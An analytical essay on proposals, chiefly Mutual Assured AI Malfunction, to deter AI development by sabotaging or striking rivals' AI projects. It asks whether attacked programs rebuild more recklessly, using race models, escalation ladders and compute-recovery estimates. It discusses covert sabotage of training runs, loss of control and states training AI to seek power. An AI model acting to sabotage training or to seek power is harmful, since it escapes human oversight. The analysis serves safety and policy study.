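# Would sabotage or strikes against AI projects produce more reckless successor programs?

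## The proposals and the assumption they share

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which developers call frontier systems, come from a few very large projects. Each project trains a model by adjusting a vast set of numerical values, the model's weights, until the software performs well across a wide range of tasks. Training takes so much computing power, or compute, that only big data centers full of specialized chips can supply it. Because the projects are few and large, a state that fears a rival's AI could try to stop the project that is building it. Disruption here means any hostile act with that aim, from covert sabotage and cyberattack to a missile strike.

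Several security writers have proposed that states threaten to disrupt AI projects, or stand ready to do so, before AI development reaches a dangerous point. Their proposals differ in who makes the threat and on what grounds, but they all assume that attacking a project makes it less dangerous. That assumption may be false, because the attacked government might rebuild in secret and in a hurry, with less testing and fewer outsiders able to observe the work.

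There is no public record of a state disabling a rival's frontier AI project, but militaries have begun to attack data centers. On March 1, 2026, drones struck three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Leaders who order such a strike on an AI project accept some risk of war to be safer from the AI. They assume that the strike won't lead to a worse AI program. If they are wrong, they will have risked war and will face a more dangerous program than before.

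### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The fullest version of the idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by being ready to disable each other's AI projects.

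The reasoning starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would most likely come from an "intelligence recursion", which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design the next generation of AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

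A rival state has reason to fear both the success and the failure of such a project. If the project succeeds and its owner keeps control of the result, the owner may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, a dominance so complete that other states' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. The project could instead end in loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop it. The damage would then spread beyond the owner's borders. Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as the default result of a recursion run at full speed with today's safeguards. Because both outcomes threaten the rival's survival, they expect the rival to act before the project finishes.

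They argue that competition raises the tolerance for risk, which bears on how an attacked state would behave. Officials who see defeat in the race as unacceptable may accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Their contrasting example is the Manhattan Project after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when the pressure had eased and the scientists could be stricter. The physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. An attack on an AI project might take a state out of the race, or it might persuade that state's leaders that their survival depends on winning.

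Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps for stopping a rival's AI project. Espionage is at the bottom. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is unpredictable enough that the victim may not know an attack took place. Then come open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, followed by physical ("kinetic") attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival powers to make the ladder explicit so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to improve their cyber capabilities so that fewer crises escalate to missile strikes.

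The threat holds only while the projects stay vulnerable. States could harden their projects by burying, dispersing, hiding or guarding them, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this can work at the scale of a frontier project. They estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it remains vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They also advise states not to try. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defenses, on the logic that a side with a good shield might feel free to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortified data centers. They also want data centers built at remote sites, so that an attack would spare cities, and inspections, so that states can tell a dangerous project from an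 ordinary commercial service. This advice is easiest to follow before any attack, because a government that has just lost a data center has a much stronger reason to bury the next one.

They expect all this to produce a stalemate that may postpone superintelligence, curtail many loss-of-control scenarios and hinder attempts at monopoly. They do not want it to last forever. They would prefer that growing wealth and easier relations eventually allow the powers to run a slow recursion together, under joint supervision and with little tolerance for risk. They also deny calling for attacks on AI facilities, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence, which described a standoff without recommending war.

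### A treaty with airstrikes behind it, and an exercise

In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke it. Such a strike would enforce a common rule, whereas under MAIM two rivals police each other. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis identifies two assumptions behind MAIM: that other states can detect a certain level of AI progress and interdict it, and that a successful interdiction forestalls smarter-than-human systems. The second assumption depends on what happens after a strike. If the offending country still has the people and can get the chips, it can begin again somewhere else, and the moratorium's members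 must then be willing to strike again.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a more recent report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. He doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive, but supposes that it is imminent or already here and works out what would follow for the United States and China. He argues that AGI would not by itself bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to convert it into wealth, weapons and influence, and could fail to do so. This weakens one of the motives behind MAIM. Even so, one of the report's nine recommendations is that the United States run a scenario exercise to test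 when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins 2026), a Futurism article drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, described the CNAS report as a call for readiness drills up to and including strikes on Chinese data centers. The lines it quotes from the report are milder. They describe what a "laggard state" could do, such as sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and consider whether a cyberattack would provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes does think officials should study the possibility of strikes, and said at an online event in early September 2026 that agencies including the Department of Defense should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. But CNAS's published recommendation is to hold the exercise, and rehearsing a decision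 can show a government that it is a bad one. The exercise could also help officials anticipate the aftermath of a strike, provided that the team playing China keeps playing after it.

### Threats that work and attacks that happen

If Washington or Beijing holds back because it expects sabotage, no project is damaged, and nobody learns how the target would have behaved after an attack. The assumption that an attack leads to less dangerous projects therefore matters fully only if deterrence fails and someone attacks.

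Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, describe a scenario close to MAIM that they call Threat of Sabotage. In it, states may actually interfere with each other's projects, or the threat alone may keep progress slow. They rate the scenario's risk of war as high and its risk of loss of control as medium. They rate both risks as low for the international halt they favor and high for a race by a single American government project. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, not measurements. They also give the whole scenario one rating, so a world of standing threats and a world of repeated attacks are both rated medium for loss of control, though the risk could differ a good deal between them.

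In practice, threatening attacks and carrying them out may be hard to separate. States already take the lower steps of the MAIM ladder against each other in other fields, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert cyberattacks partly because some of them leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. Two rivals could therefore avoid missile strikes for years while constantly damaging each other's projects.

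Something like this happens in tabletop exercises, in which participants act as governments and companies in a crisis. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, reports on two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwar or even physical strikes halted development, but concedes that the sample is small. The result also depends on how much damage the designers allow an attack to do.

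Abecassis bases the main objection to MAIM on this point. Deterrence by denial persuades an opponent that the forbidden act will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens enough harm to outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM relies on denial. But developers watch training runs closely and can resume from the last good copy when something goes wrong, so sabotage probably does little more than delay them. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent security will not give it up to avoid a delay. To deter such a government, the other side has to threaten punishment well beyond the AI project, which is more dangerous. In MAIM's defense, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have argued that the threat of sabotage steers rivals toward safer methods, and other researchers have modeled how much time a project would lose if it lost its compute. If Abecassis is even roughly right, however,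 most projects that are attacked will resume.

### The odds of an attack, and of a target that carries on

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025) reviews the debate about deterring the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI). For simplicity, it treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker. It breaks the MAIM argument into three premises and gives each a credence, which is a personal probability that the premise is true if the ones before it are.

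| Premise | Credence | A main reason for | A main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% | A small lead could widen quickly once AI automates AI research | Nuclear deterrence may survive even superintelligence |
| China attacks, and the attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | States run great risks to protect their sovereignty | Fear of retaliation, and no clear line that would trigger an attack |
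| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about AI dominance | The United States may carry on in buried or dispersed data centers |

The credences multiply to about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will in fact restrain the leader. Delaney calls this claim descriptive MAIM and distinguishes it from normative MAIM, the view that people should try to create such a regime.

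The same figures also imply a probability that Delaney does not calculate. The chance that China attacks and sets the United States back six months or more is 0.7 times 0.6, or 42 percent. Delaney's third credence implies a 40 percent chance that the United States does not back down in that case, so the chance that an American AI effort takes serious damage and keeps going is roughly 17 percent. This estimate rests on one analyst's guesses, so the exact value means little, but the scenario is clearly not a remote possibility.

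Delaney says little about how a damaged project would then behave. Delaney mentions that development might go underground, and that a developer who suspects hidden tampering might stop trusting its own models for sensitive work, but does not consider whether that distrust would lead to more careful testing or only to more delay. To judge whether MAIM is desirable, Delaney compares a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown and an unopposed American race. Delaney values the slowdown partly because it gives researchers time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Delaney allows that milder outcomes are possible, such as a limited war or continued racing, but does not include the possibility that a target rebuilds and takes greater risks than before.

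### Recovery, conduct and escalation

A successor program is whatever the attacked state or company builds next, whether it repairs the old project or starts a new one. It is reckless if it accepts a higher chance of catastrophe for the same progress, through less testing, less oversight or less outside visibility. Speed or size alone does not make it reckless. A program that moves into a bunker is less visible to outsiders, which counts toward recklessness, but its staff may test their models as carefully as before.

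Whether an attack reduces danger depends on three things that can vary separately: recovery (whether and how soon the program comes back), conduct (whether it behaves worse when it does), and escalation (whether the conflict spreads to other AI projects, other targets or general war).

The effect of an attack depends both on whether the project recovers and on how careful its successor is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project left alone has an 80 percent chance of reaching superintelligence and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 8 percent. An attack that halves the chance of reaching superintelligence cuts the risk to 4 percent, provided the successor is as careful as the original. If the successor's chance of catastrophe on reaching superintelligence rises to 20 percent, the overall risk is back to 8 percent. If it rises further, the attack has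 increased the risk, even if it set the program back by years. Any added risk of war comes on top of this.

A program's conduct after an attack should be compared with how it would have behaved without the attack, which is hard to establish. Race pressure might have weakened testing anyway, and a government might already have planned to move its data centers out of sight. There is no attacked frontier project to examine, so the evidence comes from formal models, war games, organizations that lost their leaders, weapons programs that came under attack, and AI developers under lesser kinds of pressure.

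## What theory predicts for a program that has been set back

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of AI competition that much of the later literature cites. The model does not include attacks, but it can help work out their effect, because the winner's safety precautions depend on the gap between the competitors, and sabotage changes that gap. A formal model cannot show how a particular government would react to an attack, but it can isolate one change, such as a shrinking lead, and trace its effect on the competitors' choices.

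### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and knowledge. Each also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

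Real developers face a similar trade-off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors, and countries may face the same choice if they think others are skipping precautions.

A team in the model values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out cases above 1, in which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. They also assume, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster harms every team equally.

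Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ (delta), and suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The trailing team can overtake only if it cuts its own safety below *s − Δ*. Overtaking therefore gives it a chance of just under *s − Δ* of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s(1 − e)* to the trailing team. Overtaking pays when

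*s − Δ > s(1 − e)*, which simplifies to *s > Δ/e*.

The leader can thus keep its place with any safety level up to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity. It wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest such level, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. The trailing team chooses a safety level exactly Δ below the leader's, so it would win if the leader became any more careful.

### What an attack does to the lead

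If a project has a lead of 0.4 over a rival and enmity is 0.8, its safety is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5, so the race is as likely to end in disaster as in success. The table applies the same formula to what happens if the trailing state sabotages the leader, for attacks of different sizes. In the last column, the attack also raises enmity to 1.

| Capability the target loses | Position after the attack | Winner's safety, enmity 0.8 | Winner's safety, enmity 1 |
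|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | Target leads by 0.4 | 0.5 | n/a |
| 0.3 | Target leads by 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | Level | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Attacker leads by 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | Attacker leads by 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

Light sabotage makes the race more dangerous. A target whose lead has shrunk to 0.1 can take few precautions before the attacker overtakes it. The worst attack brings the two sides level, because neither can then take any precaution without losing. Heavier attacks are less dangerous than that because they give the attacker a lead. If enmity stays the same, the damage must exceed twice the original lead before the winner is safer than it would have been without an attack. If the attack raises enmity to 1, the necessary damage rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A saboteur can't control damage this precisely, and an attack meant to destroy a project completely could half succeed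 and leave the two sides nearly level.

Every attack in the table makes the target more reckless, and the heaviest lowers its safety level from 0.5 to 0.15. The race as a whole is safer after that attack because the target now loses, and only the first AI matters in this model. If a reckless program that finishes second could still lose control of its system, the race after a heavy attack would be less safe than the figure of 0.75 suggests.

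When there are more than two teams and all capabilities are known, the gap between the best two sets the winner's safety, so the effect of sabotaging the leader depends largely on the gap between the teams behind it. Suppose two companies in one country are 0.05 apart in capability and a foreign project trails the second company by 0.4. At enmity 0.8, the winner's safety is only about 0.06. If the foreign state wrecks the leading company's project, the second company has a lead of 0.4, and safety rises to 0.5. But if the leading company were far ahead of two equally capable competitors, wrecking its project would leave a tie and lower the winner's safety.

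### Models in which time matters

The model's most important omission is the benefit of delay, which the table therefore leaves out. In the model, somebody always builds the AI, and waiting does not make it safer. An attack that set every project back five years and left the gaps between them unchanged would not affect the result, although five more years of alignment research might be very valuable. Armstrong and colleagues mention other refinements they left out, such as uncertain estimates of rivals' capability and a race that unfolds over time.

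*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later economic model of when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, so destroying resources should delay it. Extra resources can raise or lower the chance that AGI is catastrophic once someone achieves it, and the direction changes at a critical number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is dean, explains that when there are few competitors, extra resources may improve safety by letting developers work on safety and capability together. Destroying compute in a race among a few projects may therefore delay AGI but also make it more dangerous when it arrives. However, the result concerns the resources of every firm, and an attack would hit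 only one or a few.

The same model explains why a damaged project might resume even if its owners had come to fear AGI. Above the critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe at a rival firm would hit them anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for the AGI race in general, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation and fear of being beaten drives the decision. A state that has lost a data center gains little protection from stopping if the attacker's own program continues, so its response depends partly on what the attacker does after the strike. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own, and that attacking while racing ahead would probably trigger escalation.

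Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each race, pause or move at any speed between. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparedness, rises at its own steady pace, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow with the gap.

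This model has no attacks either, but its assumptions imply how much a delay is worth. Suppose the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances, and an attack sets the leading firm back by a year's progress, with no rival close behind. The firm needs two years to get as far above the threshold as it was before, because the threshold keeps rising. Everyone is safer for those two years. If the firm keeps racing, the danger then returns to its old level and continues to rise, so the benefit lasts only if someone uses that time to change how firms race.

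Whether that happens depends on the equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, they can settle into what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up. The leader goes a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold rises to its level or the rival catches up. Firms at the same level pause together, unless they are already too far above the threshold.

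A program that has been set back should thus run at full speed until it catches up, and may then stop. Being level is the worst case in *Racing to the Precipice*, but under pacing it lets both sides hold back. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other, and each can start racing again as soon as the other does.

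Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can conceal their progress. If a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a lag, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an earlier model, also examines trust, meaning a firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a "crazy type" that never stops. In the version with trust, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. Two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high, but if trust is low, both race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium.

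An attack would probably reduce both visibility and trust, because it gives the target new reasons to hide its work and to doubt that the attacker would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms, though they suggest in both papers that the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other directly. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in a single round sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Adding the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misalignment and misuse. These findings concern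 why states would sabotage each other, not how carefully a state would work after being sabotaged.

### Why those who fall behind may gamble

The trailing team in *Racing to the Precipice* cuts safety because the gamble is worthwhile for the team as a whole. Leaders may also take gambles that are bad for their own side. George Downs and David Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modeled a chief executive who conducts a war on behalf of voters. The voters cannot judge directly whether the executive's decisions were sound, so they judge by results and remove an executive who loses. Once the war is going badly, the executive has little left to lose by fighting on. If a settlement means certain removal from office and escalation offers a one-in-ten chance of victory, escalation is the better choice for the executive, even if failure would ruin the country.

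Officials who have staked their careers on an AI program could be in this position after an attack. If they will lose their posts unless the program recovers, they gain from skipping six months of safety testing, even if that increases the danger for everyone else. This argument assumes that they would be punished for the setback. But a foreign attack gives them someone else to blame, and officials who expect to keep their posts have less reason to gamble.

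Research choices can produce the same tendency without any conflict between leaders and voters. Luís Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, found conditions under which the leader in a long race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. For example, the safe technology might move a firm forward one step each period, while the risky one moves it two steps or none, with equal chances. If the leader uses the safe technology, a laggard one step behind will stay one step behind by doing the same, but the risky technology gives it an even chance of drawing level. It may fall further behind instead, but if only the winner gets the prize, losing by two steps is no worse than losing by one.

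Cabral uses "risk" to mean uncertainty about progress, not the chance of catastrophe. A damaged program that bets on an untried design for its next model takes this kind of risk, but if the bet fails, it may lose only time. A bet on an intelligence recursion could also end in loss of control. Theory of this kind therefore predicts that a program that has fallen behind will do bolder research, but it predicts recklessness only if the boldest methods are also the most dangerous.

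Evidence that people behave this way comes from sport. Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so researchers can separate the risk an athlete chooses from how well the athlete then performs. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) used data from professional competitions to study how risk-taking changed with an athlete's rank partway through. Athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while the leaders and those further down the ranking took smaller ones. This resembles the pattern in the table, where an attack that leaves the rivals close together is the most dangerous. But a failed lift harms only the lifter's own chances, and no rival had sabotaged the lifters who were behind.

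A program that falls behind can also give up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh cite research, beginning in the 1980s, on races between firms that can observe each other's progress, in which falling behind may discourage a competitor. A firm that has lost a patent race saves money by quitting, but a government that expects its rival's superintelligence to end its independence has much less reason to quit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could lower the risk that others start a preventive war over AI, raises the possibility that foreign governments would develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly to keep pace. Sabotage would add to the pressure to keep pace if it left the target further behind but still able to compete.

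### The case that threats make rivals safer

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. They propose tying the threat to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. The state would then take the chance of an attack into account when considering a recursion and would turn toward less risky methods.

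Suppose, for illustration, that a recursion gives a state a 60 percent chance of reaching its goal, while slower research under close human supervision gives it 40 percent. Without threats, the state chooses the recursion. If rivals would probably wreck a recursion but leave supervised research alone, and this lowers the recursion's chance of success to 30 percent, the state does better with supervision. The threat makes the program safer without stopping it. In terms of the earlier models, it changes the relative payoff of safe and unsafe methods, whereas indiscriminate sabotage would change only the size of the lead.

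Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that hardens its projects against attack must take the money from its research budget. If it hardens them and refuses to negotiate, they say, other states will have good evidence of its belligerent intentions and can consider stronger measures. This inference is weaker after an attack, when fear of a second strike is reason enough to harden. The cost of hardening could slow the program, but the program may instead find the money by cutting safety work.

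Steering also requires the target to know why it was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur. That may hold for deterrence in general, but a developer who blames bad luck for a sabotaged training run learns nothing about which methods provoke attacks. The covert steps low on the escalation ladder are therefore the least likely to teach the target to be careful, though they are also the least likely to start a war. Open attacks with a stated reason would teach the target more, but would also make it angrier.

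Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that MAIM makes the world more dangerous by arguing that the race to superintelligence is already dangerous and that their critics compare MAIM with a calmer world than the one that exists. Barnett and Scher also think threatened sabotage is probably safer than an international arms race. Comparing MAIM with a race is fair if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but less so if a negotiated halt is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to such a halt, because states would need inspections to make their threats precise, and those inspections would make an agreement enforceable.

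### Whether rivals can see enough to steer

The threat of attack encourages a rival to use safer methods only if the attacker can tell which methods the rival is using. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other well enough. Chips, compute and data centers are the easiest to watch, but much progress comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data, which are hard to see from outside. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model built at a much lower cost than comparable American ones. Arnold expects progress to come in spurts and from many laboratories at once, which would stretch intelligence agencies further. It is also hard to distinguish spying to watch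 a rival's progress from spying to steal it.

Arnold describes two errors Washington might make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a surge toward superintelligence, and order an attack that provokes retaliation. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act. The mistaken attack does more damage to the steering argument, because if supervised research is as likely to draw an attack as a recursion is, a state gains nothing by choosing supervision. It gains more by hiding its work, and Arnold expects states to reinforce secrecy with disinformation that understates their progress.

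Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its AI development and deliberately make it hard for an enemy to judge how far its projects have come. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Outsiders would also lose visibility into the projects, even if the staff remained careful.

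Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. Delaney objects that a recursion may have no clear beginning. As AI systems take over research tasks a few at a time, a developer can come close to full automation without any moment when a rival could say it had crossed the line. Threats tied to the riskiest method would then steer a developer only if both sides agreed on where that method starts.

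*Racing to the Precipice* complicates the case for better visibility. Suppose that two teams have an enmity of 0.8 and that each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model's formulas give a probability of disaster of about 38 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, 63 percent if each team knows only its own, and 59 percent if both capabilities are public. The risk is higher with more information because teams that know they are weak, or know that the race is close, cut their precautions. But the model doesn't let teams attack each other. If they could, ignorance would also be dangerous, since a frightened state may strike a project that posed no threat. Inspections would reduce the overall risk only if they prevented more harm from mistaken attacks than they caused by encouraging teams to cut precautions.

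*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of RAND's commentary on MAIM, argues that a state could block an attack if it reached superintelligence first. If the state's leaders believe this, the threat of attack gives them a reason to speed up the last stage of development, when careful testing matters most. A state that has already suffered one attack would have even more reason to finish before the next.

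Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence could discourage the race and leave more time to develop alignment methods and social safeguards, although other writers doubt that time gained by force would be used well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI but not stop it, because algorithms and chips keep improving while large projects are on hold. Eventually developers could pass today's frontier without big data centers. A program that resumed at that point would be smaller and easier to hide than the one the attacker had stopped.

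Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about the kind of AI that states would build under constant threat. Each side would want systems that strongly favor it, police its rival and push back by any means short of open escalation. Developers would then have reason to train their systems to seek power, one of the traits that could lead to a loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so they cannot say how much worse deterrence would make the problem, and they leave its net effect on misalignment undecided. An actual attack would strengthen the incentive to build power-seeking AI, since a government that had lost a project to sabotage would have an obvious use for AI that can defend the next one and retaliate.

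## How long an attack would delay an AI program

A state that loses its data centers keeps its researchers, its orders for new chips and probably copies of its software stored elsewhere. An attack would therefore mainly delay its AI program, and the length of the delay affects how the successor program behaves. A delay of a few months leaves little time for alignment research or negotiation. It may also leave the target close to its rivals, which *Racing to the Precipice* treats as the dangerous position. A delay of a decade could take the target out of the race altogether.

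### Why lost compute comes back quickly

The world's stock of AI chips has grown so fast that most of it is always recent. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if chips never wore out. An attack can destroy only the chips that exist at the time, and factories will deliver a larger quantity over the following year.

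Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Without an attack, 150 new units would arrive over the next year, bringing the total to 250. If an attack destroys 90 of the original 100 but the new units still arrive, the country ends the year with 160. It regains its old level of 100 after about eight months, when the first 90 new units are in place.

In general, let the stock grow *g*-fold a year and let the attack destroy a share *f* of it. After *t* years, the stock is *gᵗ − f* times its size on the day of the attack. It is back to its old size when *gᵗ = 1 + f*, which gives

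*t = ln(1 + f) / ln(g)*.

With *f* = 0.9 and *g* = 2.5, the delay is 0.642 divided by 0.916, or 0.70 years. The same calculation gives the delay in reaching any later level. The country reaches the 250 units due after one year when it would otherwise have had 340, about four months late.

| Share of compute destroyed | Time to regain the old level | Delay in reaching the level due after one year | Delay in reaching the level due after two years |
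|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.3 months | 2.4 months | 1.0 month |
| 90 percent | 8.4 months | 4.0 months | 1.8 months |
| All | 9.1 months | 4.4 months | 1.9 months |

Even losing every chip would delay a program by only nine months, the time its stock takes to double. The delay also shrinks as the program grows, since losing 90 units delays a country with 625 less than a country with 100.

The growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure covers new chips worldwide, while the calculation requires the growth rate of one country's whole stock. The two rates can differ for a time. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the target's stock tripled every year, it would recover from a 90 percent loss in seven months. If growth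 slowed to a doubling every year, recovery would take eleven months, and the stock would reach the level due after one year more than six months late. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant.

The calculation assumes a single attack that leaves chip factories working and the target's supply of chips intact. A country that buys its chips abroad may lose that supply if the seller sides with the attacker. Nobody has to rebuild the ruined data centers, because the new chips go to sites that developers had already planned, but those sites must open on time. Chips can also sit for a while after delivery before anyone installs them. Funding must continue too, and investors and insurers may avoid data centers once armed forces start hitting them, as happened in the Gulf in March 2026. The government would then have to decide whether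 to cover the cost.

The calculation also counts only the chips a program has at a given date, but progress may depend on all the computing it has done by then. By that measure, the attacked program never makes up the work it missed while its chips were gone. After a 90 percent loss, it would reach the total it would otherwise have reached after one year about five months late instead of four.

### A model of destroyed compute

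A quantitative model from 2026 drops some of these assumptions for the United States and China. The modeler starts from the amount of effective compute a country needs to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, so a developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the computation doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

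The modeler then projects each country's compute from a published forecast and Epoch AI's data on existing data centers. A separate model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how fast algorithms improve. More compute speeds up that improvement because researchers run experiments to test new algorithms, and AI systems increasingly help design those experiments. The modeler then removes the compute that an attack would destroy, runs the projection again and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

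Better algorithms make up for some of the missing chips. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms become three times as efficient every year regardless of hardware. After a 90 percent loss, effective compute returns to its old level in about five months rather than eight, and it reaches the level originally expected at one year about two months late. In practice, a program with fewer chips would also find better algorithms more slowly, and the model includes both effects.

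The results agree with the simple calculation where the two overlap. An attack that destroys 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute, and nothing else, hardly changes the date of superintelligence. The delay is much longer if chip production also stops, or if the attacker keeps destroying new compute as it comes into use. The modeler's rough estimate of the delay is one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. By then the country has installed most of the chips it needs, and it keeps its algorithmic progress even if it loses hardware.

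Halting chip production causes the longest delay when it happens years before superintelligence, but the attacker then has little evidence that its rival is close to building anything dangerous. By the time that evidence appears, an attack gains less time.

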